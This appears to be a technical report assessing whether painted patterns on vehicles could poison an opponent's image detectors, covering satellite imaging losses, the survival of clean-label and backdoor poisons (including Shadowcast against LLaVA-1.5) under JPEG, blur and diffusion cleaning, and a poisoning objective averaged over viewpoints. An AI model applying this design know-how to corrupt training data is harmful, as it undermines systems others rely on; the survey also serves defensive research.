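A picture's sharpness depends on more than pixel size, because the lens spreads the light from every point over neighboring pixels and blurs fine stripes into gray. Engineers describe this with the modulation transfer function, which gives the fraction of a pattern's contrast that the optics and sensor keep, depending on how fine the pattern is. Very broad stripes keep nearly all of their contrast, and finer ones keep less. *The Benefits of Very Low Earth Orbit for Earth Observation Missions* (2020) explains that each part of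 the system has its own fraction and that the fractions multiply. A square pixel alone keeps at most 64 percent of the contrast of smoothly shaded stripes one pixel wide, because it averages all the light that falls on it. The lens and the satellite's motion reduce that further.

Stripes one pixel wide are the finest a sensor can record without turning them into a false, coarser pattern. Engineers call this limit the Nyquist frequency and usually report how much contrast the sensor keeps there. Latry, Fourest and Thiebaut (2012), in *Restoration Technique for Pleiades-HR Panchromatic Images*, measured that contrast for the French satellite Pléiades, the predecessor of Pléiades Neo, by pointing it at stars. Cantrell, Christopherson and colleagues (2021), in *System Characterization Report on the WorldView-3 Imager*, and Vrabel, Bresnahan and colleagues (2024), in *System Characterization Report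 on Vision-1*, tested two other commercial satellites.

| Satellite | Band | Contrast kept by one-pixel stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Pléiades | Black-and-white | 0.16 |
| WorldView-3 | Blue, green and red | 0.18–0.19 |
| WorldView-3 | Near infrared | 0.09 |
| Vision-1 | Black-and-white | 0.05 |
| Vision-1 | Color | 0.29–0.36 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Pléiades figure describes the instrument before any sharpening and the WorldView-3 figures describe a finished product. Latry and colleagues explain that the Pléiades value is deliberately low because this allows a smaller telescope and suppresses false patterns.

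Whether stripes this fine appear in the image also depends on how the pixel grid lines up with them, which the truck's owner can't control. If each pixel covers exactly one stripe, the image shows alternating light and dark pixels. If the grid is shifted by half a pixel, each pixel covers half of a light stripe and half of a dark one, and the pattern disappears.

### How much is left of 8 levels

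If the air preserves roughly 0.7 of the pattern's contrast and the camera roughly 0.2, stripes that started 8 levels above and below the average end up $8\times0.7\times0.2$, or about 1.1 levels, above and below it. With the 0.16 measured for Pléiades, about 0.9 levels remain. The black-and-white band of Vision-1 would leave less than 0.3. The 0.7 is an assumption, since transmittance depends on the weather and the color of the light, but it matters less than the camera's blur. Even in perfectly clear air, Pléiades would leave only 1.3 levels.

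Sensor noise is about the same size. A sensor records each pixel as a whole number, on Pléiades between 0 and 4,095, and the number varies a little at random even over an evenly lit surface. Latry and colleagues measured a typical error of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{5.14+0.039\,S}$$

where $S$ is the pixel's value. At a value of 279, a fairly dark surface, the error is 4. To compare this with our stripes, we need to know how the software converts the satellite's scale to 0–255. Few scenes use the satellite's whole range, so suppose that this one spans 1,000 values, which the software stretches across the 255 levels. One level then equals about 4 of the satellite's steps. The noise comes to about 1 level, slightly more than what is left of the stripes. A scene with a narrower range would have more noise on the 0–255 scale, and one with a wider range less.

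*Enhancing Image Resolution* (2024), a simulation study for two Indian satellites, uses a common engineering rule that sets a camera's resolution limit where the remaining contrast falls to four times the noise-to-signal ratio. By that rule, light and dark stripes would have to differ by 16 of Pléiades' brightness steps to be resolved, but the painted stripes differ by 7.

Intelligence agencies grade images from 0 to 9 on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which combines pixel size, blur and noise. Airbus gives Pléiades Neo a 5.8. The scale is based on what trained analysts can make out, so it is a poor guide to what a neural network might pick up. An analyst needs to see a stripe against its neighbors, but a network can add up faint responses over the whole roof. Random noise partly cancels in that sum, so over 200 pixels it grows only about 14 times, while the effect of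 a pattern the network responds to can grow 200 times. A pattern as weak as the noise might therefore still influence training if later processing doesn't remove it.

### From the sensor to the training set

Much of that processing removes faint, fine detail on purpose. Pléiades compresses its images on board because it can't store or send them in full. The method splits an image into layers, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and stores each layer as a set of numbers. When space runs out, it drops the smallest numbers, beginning with the finest layer. Every block of 16 rows by 1,496 columns gets the same amount of storage, so a faint pattern on a plain roof is more likely to vanish if the rest of the block shows a busy city. The sensor records 12 bits per pixel. Latry and colleagues found visible blurring below 2.86 bits per pixel and chose 3.33 for the black-and-white images.

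On the ground, software sharpens the picture by boosting the fine layers that the lens weakened. This restores some of the stripes' contrast but boosts the noise just as much, so a noise filter follows. The filter estimates how large each number would be if the picture contained only noise, uses that estimate as a threshold, and shrinks any number below it. Such a filter suppresses one-pixel stripes as weak as ours. A pattern slightly above the threshold could survive and even end up sharper than it was before processing.

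Suppliers may soon replace these steps with neural networks. *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) tests one such network for use on the satellite and measures the sharpness and noise of its output. Such a network could process a painted pattern differently than a fixed filter would, and an outsider would have trouble predicting how.

Imaging loses more color detail than brightness detail. Pléiades Neo records black-and-white pixels 0.3 meters wide and color pixels 1.2 meters wide, and software merges them into a sharp color picture. Each color pixel covers 16 black-and-white ones. The merged picture has 48 color values for that patch of ground, but the satellite measured only 19 numbers there, 16 for brightness and one each for red, green and blue. Someone poisoning a digital image can set all 48 independently. Fine painted stripes that differ in hue but not in brightness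 will almost disappear from the merged picture. Cantrell and colleagues also found that the bands on WorldView-3 are misaligned by as much as 0.19 of a pixel.

Map correction software then turns the picture so that north is up, corrects for the terrain, and calculates each new pixel on a regular grid from the old ones around it. A new pixel halfway between a light stripe and a dark one gets their average value, so some of the stripes disappear. Maps made from pictures taken from the side also contain fewer measurements than pixels. At 30 degrees, Pléiades Neo's pixels measure 35 by 42 centimeters, but the finished map still has pixels of 30 by 30, about 1.6 for each one that the satellite recorded.

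For buyers who want ordinary 8-bit files, Airbus next reduces the satellite's 4,096 possible brightness values to 256. It does so by stretching the range of values in each picture, so the same gray paint can get one number in a picture with snow and another in a picture without. Buyers can also choose files corrected for the air's normal scattering, but Airbus notes that haze, dust and thin cloud remain.

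The last losses happen on the opponent's computers. A buyer may choose a file with or without lossy compression, and experiments have measured how that compression affects digital poisons. Training software then cuts the picture into tiles and often shrinks them. For the cloud detector, the researchers cut each Sentinel-2 scene into four and used 20-meter pixels, although some of the satellite's bands have 10-meter pixels. If a drone photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 640, each new pixel covers about six old ones across, and one-pixel stripes average out to gray.

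### Which losses an attacker could predict

Some of these losses are nearly the same every time. An attacker can measure paint samples in a laboratory, as the cloud researchers did. For several commercial satellites, the average blur, height, pixel size and time of day of imaging are public. The design program can allow for these losses, as Geiping and colleagues allowed for random cropping when they made their poisons.

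Other losses change with every pass, because haze, season, viewing angle, the position of the pixel grid and the stretch to 256 levels differ from one picture to the next. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) point out that a satellite may return every few days to a scene whose vegetation and light have changed, and that a painted pattern has to work in all of those pictures without adjustment. They consider it unrealistic in most cases to model every physical effect precisely. Aircraft are less regular than satellites, and Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, notes that even the sharpness of aerial pictures can change between flights with altitude, speed and viewing direction.

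Attackers can compensate by designing the pattern to work on average across many simulated conditions. This works best for features that survive most of those conditions, which one-pixel stripes do not.

### Bolder and coarser patterns

A painter needn't stay within the 8 levels that keep pixel edits hidden. For one-pixel stripes to appear 8 levels above and below their average in a Pléiades image, they would have to be painted 71 levels above and below it, because $71\times0.7\times0.16\approx8$. On a roof of medium brightness, that means alternating dark gray and light gray, which are ordinary paint colors.

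Wider stripes help even more. The table below approximates the blur with a bell-shaped curve that fits the measured 0.16 at one pixel. The real curve also rises steeply as stripes widen.

| Stripe width in pixels | Width on the ground, Pléiades | Contrast kept by the camera | Left of 8 levels | Left of 80 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 m | 16% | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 63% | 3.5 | 35 |
| 4 | 2.8 m | 89% | 5.0 | 50 |
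| 8 | 5.6 m | 97% | 5.4 | 54 |

The last two columns include the assumed transmittance of 0.7. Bold stripes two pixels wide have contrast far above the noise, and the filter and compression are unlikely to erase them. The position of the pixel grid also affects them much less, since a half-pixel shift blurs their edges but leaves most of their contrast.

A painter who uses broad patches gives up detail. Digital poisons set thousands of separate values, and a truck may not have room for thousands of broad patches. A roof 8 meters long and 2.5 meters wide covers about 40 pixels in a Pléiades image, which leaves space for two or three patches four pixels wide. In the drone picture, with its 1.6-centimeter pixels, the same roof has room for about 4,700 such patches, more than the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image. Shrinking the photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 640 would cut that to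 about 120. A strong attack of this kind is therefore easier to imagine against pictures from a low-flying drone, if the opponent keeps them at full size, than against satellite images.

Extra contrast doesn't make up for lost precision in a gradient-matching poison. If a bold version lands a pixel or two off, or at a different angle, it adds a large change in the wrong place. Cheng and colleagues' colored squares are a better model for painted patterns. The detector learned them as visible objects, so a little blur or haze should weaken them much less than it would a poison made of faint pixel changes.

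## Do clean-label poisons survive compression, noise and resizing on a computer?

Many researchers have blurred, shrunk, compressed or added noise to poisoned image files and then trained models on them, usually to test a defense. These changes imitate part of the imaging chain, and no existing measurement comes closer to showing what a camera might do to a painted poison. The results range from complete failure of the attack to almost no loss of effectiveness.

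### How JPEG removes fine detail

JPEG software divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites the brightness of each block as 64 numbers. One number gives the block's average, and each of the others gives the strength of a wave pattern, ranging from broad to fine. The software divides each number by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Finer patterns mostly get larger steps because people see them less well, so weak, fine patterns round to zero and disappear. A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls all the step sizes.

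At full strength, the one-pixel stripes from the previous section are 8 levels above and below the average. If they line up with the blocks, most of that strength goes into one of each block's 64 numbers, giving it a value of about 58. In the JPEG standard's example table, the step for that number is 31 at quality 75, 61 at quality 50 and 122 at quality 25, so the stripes survive the two higher settings and vanish at the lowest. Stripes that the air and a satellite camera have already weakened to about 1 level vanish even at quality 75.

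Digital poisons are less regular than stripes. If a poison raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by 8 in no particular pattern, it changes each of the 64 numbers by about 8. At quality 75, a change of 8 is normally too small to register in about two thirds of the numbers, and at quality 25 it is too small in all of them.

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on poisons for image generators in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* Textual inversion teaches a generator a new object from a few photographs, and people who don't want their pictures copied can poison them so that the generator learns the object badly. The programs that compute such poisons change most pixels by the maximum allowed, so the changes cluster around the largest permitted increase and the largest permitted decrease. After JPEG compression at quality 25, the differences from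 the original pictures formed a single bell-shaped hump, much like random noise.

Those differences include JPEG's own errors, so the hump doesn't prove that the poison was gone. Training showed that some of it remained. The researchers scored how closely the generated pictures resembled the original photographs. Training on clean photographs gave a score of 0.46, and training on photographs with six kinds of poison gave an average of 0.21. Compressing the poisoned photographs first raised the average to 0.37, which recovered about two thirds of the loss. Two cleaning methods based on image generators did worse, at 0.19 and 0.24, and one of them also cut the score for clean photographs to 0.25.

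### Compression before training

Compression did more damage to poisons that need a precise effect. In *PUREVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) poisoned CIFAR-10 with three clean-label attacks and trained ResNet-18 on the poisoned data, with and without JPEG compression.

| Attack | Success without JPEG | Success with JPEG | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
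| Gradient matching | 44% | 0% | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor | 44% | 1.8% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Bullseye polytope, fine-tuning | 46% | 0% | 89.8% | 90.4% |

Branch and colleagues don't state the compression quality. They give 8/255 and 16/255 as typical limits for such attacks without saying which they used. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so each JPEG block covers a sixteenth of the image.

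Compression had much less effect in *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The attack targeted LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, while its owner fine-tuned it on 3,500 pictures with descriptions. In one task, the attackers changed each color value in photographs of low-fuel lights by at most 8/255, so that inside the network they resembled photographs of check-engine lights. The descriptions correctly mentioned low-fuel lights. With 50 poisoned pictures, the fine-tuned model mistook new photographs of check-engine lights for low-fuel lights more than 80 percent of the time. In another task, it identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95 percent of the time.

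When the researchers compressed every training picture with JPEG, the attack remained effective in three of its four tasks. They then added an approximation of JPEG to the program that designs the poisons, and success rates improved in most cases. They plotted these results without listing exact rates, so the drop in success rate is hard to compare with the one in Branch's table.

Research on evasion attacks followed the same course. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that one team proposed JPEG compression as a very effective defense, and another bypassed it by writing a differentiable version of JPEG, which let attackers account for compression when optimizing their attacks. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) studied poisons that make a whole dataset useless for training. It found that existing methods were vulnerable to JPEG, and that a method that modeled compression in advance was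 much more robust. An attacker who knows that the defender will use JPEG can apparently prevent much of the damage to the attack.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, attacked image search systems that turn each picture into a short code and find similar pictures by comparing codes. They used gradient matching with a limit of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so that searching with one chosen photograph would return pictures of the wrong class. When they compressed that photograph with JPEG at quality 85, the success rate changed from 69 to 65 percent on one system and from 76 to 77 percent on another. This suggests that the target can look slightly different when the attack takes place, which matters for a launcher that a drone photographs again. The researchers didn't compress the poisoned training pictures, so the test doesn't show whether the poisons would survive compression.

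### Blur, noise and resizing

In *DP^2-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of damage on one kind of poison. The poison is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model on somebody's private photographs to identify that person. It changed each color value by at most 8/255, and the program that designed it allowed for random blur, noise, resizing, cropping and covered patches, but not JPEG. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the damaged photographs and counted how often it identified the person in new pictures, so a low figure means that the poison still worked.

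| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Person identified |
|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 94.0% |
| Poisoned, no damage | 2.1% |
| Poisoned, then resized | 3.3% |
| Poisoned, then partly covered | 6.7% |
| Poisoned, weaker noise | 20.1% |
| Poisoned, stronger noise | 15.0% |
| Poisoned, then cropped | 18.9% |
| Poisoned, blur over 3 × 3 pixels | 15.2% |
| Poisoned, blur over 5 × 5 pixels | 32.4% |
| Poisoned, JPEG quality 75 | 16.5% |
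| Poisoned, JPEG quality 50 | 24.4% |

The poison kept most of its effect throughout. Blur did the most damage even though the program had allowed for it, and every real camera adds blur. Part of that last rise may not reflect real recognition, because Miao and colleagues noticed that after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat memorized names whatever the picture showed. Differences of a few points probably mean little, since the stronger noise appeared to do less damage than the weaker noise.

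These figures also depend on poisoning every photograph. When the researchers poisoned only 20 percent, the model still identified the person 84.6 percent of the time. An army that owns every truck of a certain type might manage to poison nearly every picture of that type. But the detector would then fail to recognize the truck, and testing tends to expose that kind of failure.

Resizing did little harm to the poison in this test, and an attacker who can edit files can even use it to hide a backdoor's trigger. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid a black square in pictures 256 pixels wide so that it showed clearly only after software had shrunk them to 32. The backdoor worked as well as one with a visible square. Like *TransCAB*, the method depends on setting exact pixel values, which someone painting an object can't do.

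### Cleaning the pictures with an image generator

Besides compressing the training pictures, a defender can add random noise to every one and then remove it. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noise drowns out the poison, and the generator fills in what an ordinary picture would contain.

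The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defender repeats the procedure many times with fresh noise, trains a network on each cleaned dataset, and lets the networks vote on every test picture. The votes let the defender calculate how much an attacker could have altered the training data without changing the result of the vote. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks for this. The guarantee covers only changes of roughly 2/255, but in their experiments the defense also stopped many attacks that used changes of 16/255.

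They ran each attack 100 times on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, followed by the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Attack | No cleaning | Light cleaning (noise level 0.1) | Stronger cleaning (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope, fine-tuning, limit on each value | 100% (93.5%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) |
| Gradient matching, from scratch, limit on each value | 65% (92.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 3% (71.9%) |
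| Gradient matching, from scratch, limit on the total change | 71% (92.2%) | 54% (86.4%) | 10% (72.3%) |
| Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, from scratch, limit on the total change | 40.5% (92.4%) | 66.5% (84.4%) | 19.5% (71.8%) |

Light cleaning lowered accuracy by almost nothing when the victim fine-tuned a network, but by about six points when the victim trained one from scratch. Stronger cleaning lowered the accuracy of the network trained from scratch by about 20 points, which few builders would accept. The loss was smaller when training started from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection. At noise level 0.25, accuracy was 79 percent with pretraining and 72 percent without it. With pretraining, gradient matching succeeded only 14 percent of the time without any cleaning and never at noise level 0.25.

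The cleaning failures in the lower two rows are relevant to paint. A limit on the total change lets the attacker alter some pixels strongly and leave others alone, whereas the usual limit keeps every change small. After light cleaning, gradient matching still succeeded 54 percent of the time under the limit on total change, compared with 9 percent under the usual limit. Sleeper Agent succeeded more often after light cleaning than before it, which the researchers don't explain. Light cleaning also failed on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, where bullseye polytope still succeeded every time. Stronger cleaning reduced that to between 10 and 15 percent.

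Cleaning reduces accuracy substantially on small datasets. In a test with 2,500 fine-tuning pictures and a limit of 8/255, it cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 100 to 10 percent, but accuracy fell from 69 to 56 percent. A team with as few pictures as TNO might decide that the protection isn't worth the lost accuracy.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack that withstood a similar defense. Cleaning with a diffusion model reduced its success rate from 98 to 78 percent on a CIFAR-10 dataset, from 72 to 51 percent on ImageNet pictures and from 98 to 82 percent on portraits. Some poisons are therefore sturdier than those in Hong's experiments.

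### Random changes during training

Random cropping and flipping weakened feature collision, convex polytope and gradient matching in the experiments described earlier, although gradient matching lost little when the attacker had planned for these changes. Shadowcast remained effective in all four tasks when Xu and colleagues randomly resized and cropped the training pictures, even if the attacker had not planned for it. Planning made the attack stronger.

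Some builders go further and mix pictures, either by averaging two pictures and their labels (mixup) or by pasting a piece of one picture into another (CutMix). *DP-InstaHide* (2021) found both extremely effective against feature collision, in which the attacker designs each poison separately. Gradient matching resisted mixtures of two pictures fairly well, but mixing four stopped it when the attacker was unaware of the defense. The best defense against an attacker who had planned for the mixing was to make four copies of each picture with random parts blanked out and train on whichever copy the network handled worst. However, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) found that ordinary mixup worked best against gradient matching among the methods it tried that didn't reduce accuracy.

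### Why the results differ

Shadowcast and bullseye polytope both attack a pretrained network, so fine-tuning doesn't explain why only Shadowcast survived compression. Stronger perturbations don't explain it either, because Shadowcast kept its changes within 8/255. Hong and colleagues consider attacks at that limit trivial to defeat on CIFAR-10 and doubled it to give the attacker a better chance.

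Picture size is a likelier reason. LLaVA-1.5 takes in pictures 336 pixels wide, which contain about 110 times as many color values as a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker can lose most of those values and still have many pushing in the same direction. Fine-tuning also left the part of LLaVA-1.5 that processes pictures unchanged, so its features remained where the attacker expected them. None of these studies varied picture size alone, so the picture-size explanation is untested.

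Whether a poison survives also depends on the attack's goal. Miao's poison only has to keep a model from learning, and it can use every training picture. Gradient matching has to cause one specific error using about one percent of the pictures, so losing a little of the poison can make the attack fail.

Planning for the damage in advance also helped the attacker, with JPEG as with random cropping.

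### How far a computer test can stand in for a camera

All of these tests begin with a poison whose pixels have exactly the values the attacker's program chose, and most then apply one kind of damage at a time. A painted pattern would have to pass through the whole imaging chain, with each step acting on the output of the one before. The JPEG example above shows how the damage can add up, since compression at quality 75 preserves stripes of 8 levels but erases the same stripes after a satellite has photographed them.

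The pattern's position and tilt also change from frame to frame. Random cropping simulates the shifts in position, but only by whole pixels and only after the image has been captured. None of these tests varies the viewing angle or the light on a poisoned object.

Nearly all the tests also use faint changes, so they may underestimate how well bold paint survives. JPEG compression would remove little from a patch several JPEG blocks wide, such as one of Cheng's colored squares. But Cheng's team didn't report how well the squares work after blur or compression, and none of the studies in this section tested similar patches on a detector.

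## Can a poison be optimized in advance for changing viewpoints and light?

Researchers who attack trained networks faced changing viewpoints and light as soon as they began printing and photographing their patterns. They designed each pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. A poisoner could aim for the same average, but would have to calculate it through a training run that hasn't happened yet.

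### Why the first printed attacks faded

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the cropped images through an InceptionV3 classifier. Their methods for altering the photographs included the fast method and the least-likely-class method. The fast method changes every color value once, by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raises the network's error. The least-likely-class method takes many small steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

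With a budget of 16/255, the least-likely-class method was a stronger attack than the fast method on image files but a weaker one on photographed printouts. The network recognized 1 percent of the pictures altered by this method when they were files and 60 percent when they were printed and photographed. For the fast method, it recognized 36 percent in both cases. The table gives the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing.

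| Budget | Fast method | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 72.2% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 86.3% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 90.3% |
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 82.1% |

Each rate comes from 102 pictures or fewer, so small differences mean little. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that many small steps produce subtle adjustments that depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. Gradient-matching poisons are also optimized over hundreds of small steps, so they may well share this weakness.

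The team then simulated one kind of damage at a time. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 20 percent of the attacks, whatever the method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80 to 90 percent of the multi-step attacks. By this measure, the lens, sensor and file format are a bigger problem for a painted poison than the height of the sun.

For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. A YOLO detector found 65 percent of the unaltered signs at the shorter distance and 28 percent at the longer one. It found 29 and 27 percent of the signs that the team had altered in many small steps, so the alterations more than halved detection at 0.5 meters but made almost no difference at 1.5 meters.

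The fast method worked better from farther away against a separate traffic sign classifier. At 0.5 meters, the classifier recognized 47 percent of the altered signs and 67 percent of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 meters, it recognized 7 percent and 30 percent. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the classifier attack's coarser patterns, which a camera picks up better from a distance. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

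### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed the same month that this was possible. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for the coloring of an object that works best on average:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{\text{adv}}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

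Here $x$ is the object's original coloring and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ is one set of viewing conditions, which turns a coloring into a picture. The attacker draws these conditions at random from the range $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. $P(y^{\text{adv}}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network gives the wrong class for the picture $t(x')$. The last term measures how different the altered object looks in LAB, a color scale on which equal distances look about equally large to people, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

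A program can't average over infinitely many views, so at each step it renders 40, calculates how a change in each color would affect the network's answers, and adjusts the coloring. This works because, for a given view, every pixel is a weighted sum of colors on the object plus a constant. Haze and lens blur fit this form, since haze adds a constant and blur averages neighboring colors. The rounding in JPEG doesn't, so attackers have to approximate it.

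The team 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball designed to make InceptionV3 classify the turtle as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2, and the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10. While designing the objects, the team had varied the simulated light from half to twice its normal strength and each color channel by 30 percent in either direction.

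Athalye and colleagues explain that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change. Across 1,000 flat images, their method produced the chosen error in 96.4 percent of simulated views, with very small changes. Across 200 combinations of simulated solid object and wrong class, it succeeded in 83.4 percent of views, and the average change per pixel was about 100 times as large. They add that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and that no solution exists if the range is too wide.

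Most later work on physical attacks uses some version of this average. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reviews 69 papers and lists widely used ranges, including rotation by up to 15 degrees and scaling from 0.25 to 1.25. Those ranges suit signs and pedestrians, which stand upright, but a truck seen from above can point in any direction.

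### Printable colors and smooth patterns

Designers usually add two penalties to the average. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, combined them in a simple formula for a cardboard square that hides the person holding it from a detector:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{nps}}\;+\;\beta\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{d_{i,j}^2+r_{i,j}^2}\;+\;L_{\text{obj}}$$

The program adjusts the colors of the pattern's cells to minimize $L$. $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the picture, and $L_{\text{nps}}$ is the non-printability score, which the cloud-detector researchers also used. For each cell, $d_{i,j}$ and $r_{i,j}$ are the color differences from the neighbors below and to the right. The sum weighted by $\beta$, called total variation, therefore grows with every abrupt change between neighboring cells. Wang and colleagues explain that cameras are unlikely to capture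 extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so a pattern full of them may not work outdoors.

A total variation penalty pushes a pattern toward broad patches, which survive blur best. Stripes two cells wide have half as many edges as stripes one cell wide, so at the same contrast they get about half the penalty. But the penalty doesn't account for the camera. Whether a smooth design stays legible depends on how large the attacker prints each cell and how much ground each pixel covers.

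Both penalties remain in use, for example in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), but they also weaken the pattern. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), a printed patch was supposed to make a detector report a stop sign, but the detector's confidence stayed below the required 0.5, which the paper attributes to the limited range of colors. Athalye and colleagues used no such penalty and instead treated printing errors as another random condition, because their printer's colors varied between prints.

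The more exactly the attacker knows the printer and camera, the fainter the pattern can be. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats Kurakin's experiment with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed the ordinary attacks, but many attacks built using the network's error on photographs of the printouts reduced its accuracy to zero. A truck's owner can't use this method because it requires photographs from the opponent's camera.

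Simulating more conditions doesn't always help. Du and colleagues optimized one set of aerial patches with random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise, and a second set with simulated sun glare, snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves as well. They then tested both sets digitally on images with simulated weather. In the street scene, patches designed without weather lowered the cars' objectness scores by an average of 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for those designed with it. In the car park, the figures were 77 and 69 percent. The team did not explain this result. Perhaps a small patch has limited capacity, so optimizing it for more conditions makes it less effective in each.

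### The same average for a poison

Suppose the owner paints a pattern $q$ on trucks so that the opponent's network will later mistake a launcher for a truck. Combining the average over views with the two-level problem from the section on how poisons work gives

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t_1,\dots,t_P\sim T,\;z\sim\mathcal{V}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(z,\theta(q,t_1,\dots,t_P)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

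$$\text{where}\quad\theta(q,t_1,\dots,t_P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathcal{L}\big(F(t_i(q),\theta),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=P+1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of patterns the owner could paint. The opponent trains on $N$ pictures, $P$ of which show painted trucks. Each $t_i$ is the combination of angle, light, air and camera that produced picture $i$. A later photograph of the launcher, $z$, is drawn from the range $\mathcal{V}$ of ways it might appear. The remaining symbols keep their earlier meanings.

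In an evasion attack, the conditions change only the image, because the network is already trained. Thys and colleagues, for example, freeze every weight while they adjust their patch. In a poisoning attack, the conditions also affect the network's weights, because the network is trained on the $P$ photographs. The owner therefore has to average over the networks that different flights might produce and, for each network, over the ways the launcher might appear in its input images.

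The owner has to work out how changing one color alters the photographs, how those photographs alter the network's weights, and how the new weights alter its answer for a different object. Gradient matching shortens this calculation by assuming that an alignment found on a surrogate network will last through training. Each source of uncertainty about the photographs makes that assumption less reliable.

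The owner also has far less to adjust than someone who edits files. An attacker who poisons 500 CIFAR-10 images can change each one separately, which gives about 1.5 million color values to set. A painted truck has the same pattern in every photograph. A roof with room for the 4,700 patches estimated earlier for a drone picture has about 14,000 color values, and the 120 patches left after shrinking have 360. Painting several trucks differently would add more, but the total would still be far below 1.5 million.

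Geiping and colleagues could simulate crops and flips exactly when they optimized their poison. The owner of a painted object cannot do this for viewpoint and light, because the opponent determines them for each photograph after the paint has dried.

Repeated photographs give the owner an advantage because a poison can fail in some and still succeed through the others, whereas an evasion patch can't make up for failing in one photograph by working in another. If the effect on the weights has a steady part and a part that varies with the view, then over 15 independent photographs the steady part grows 15 times and the varying part only about four times. But 15 frames from a single flight share the same sun, camera and weather, so much of the variation wouldn't cancel.

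### A target that turns

Chen and colleagues studied half of this problem by averaging over the views $z$ of the object the attacker wants misread, but they kept the poisons as ordinary edited files.

The first experiment used gradient matching and photographs of 20 real cars, with each car shown from about 100 angles as it turned through a full circle. When the attacker knew only one photograph of a car, the poisoned network usually misclassified the car only from angles close to that one. In the next experiment, the attacker had ten photographs from different angles, and the attack was tested on the rest. The attacker poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 16/255.

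Gradient matching, as Geiping and colleagues designed it, compares only the directions of two gradients. Chen and colleagues argue that their sizes matter too. A network already classifies ordinary, correctly labeled pictures well, so those pictures push on its weights only weakly. If the poisons also push weakly, the clean pictures can outweigh them. The new method therefore minimizes

$$\|g_p-g_t\|_2^2\;\times\;\mathcal{B}$$

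where $g_p$ and $g_t$ are now averages over the poisons and over the known photographs of the target, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the earlier measure of how far their directions differ. The first factor shrinks only when the gradients also have similar sizes. The attacker also retrains the surrogate on the unfinished poisons four times along the way, which brings it closer to the network that the victim will end up with.

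| Victim's network | Direction only | Distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small five-layer network | 30.4% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| VGG11 | 75.2% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 81.9% |
| Average | 63.7% | 77.0% | 83.2% |

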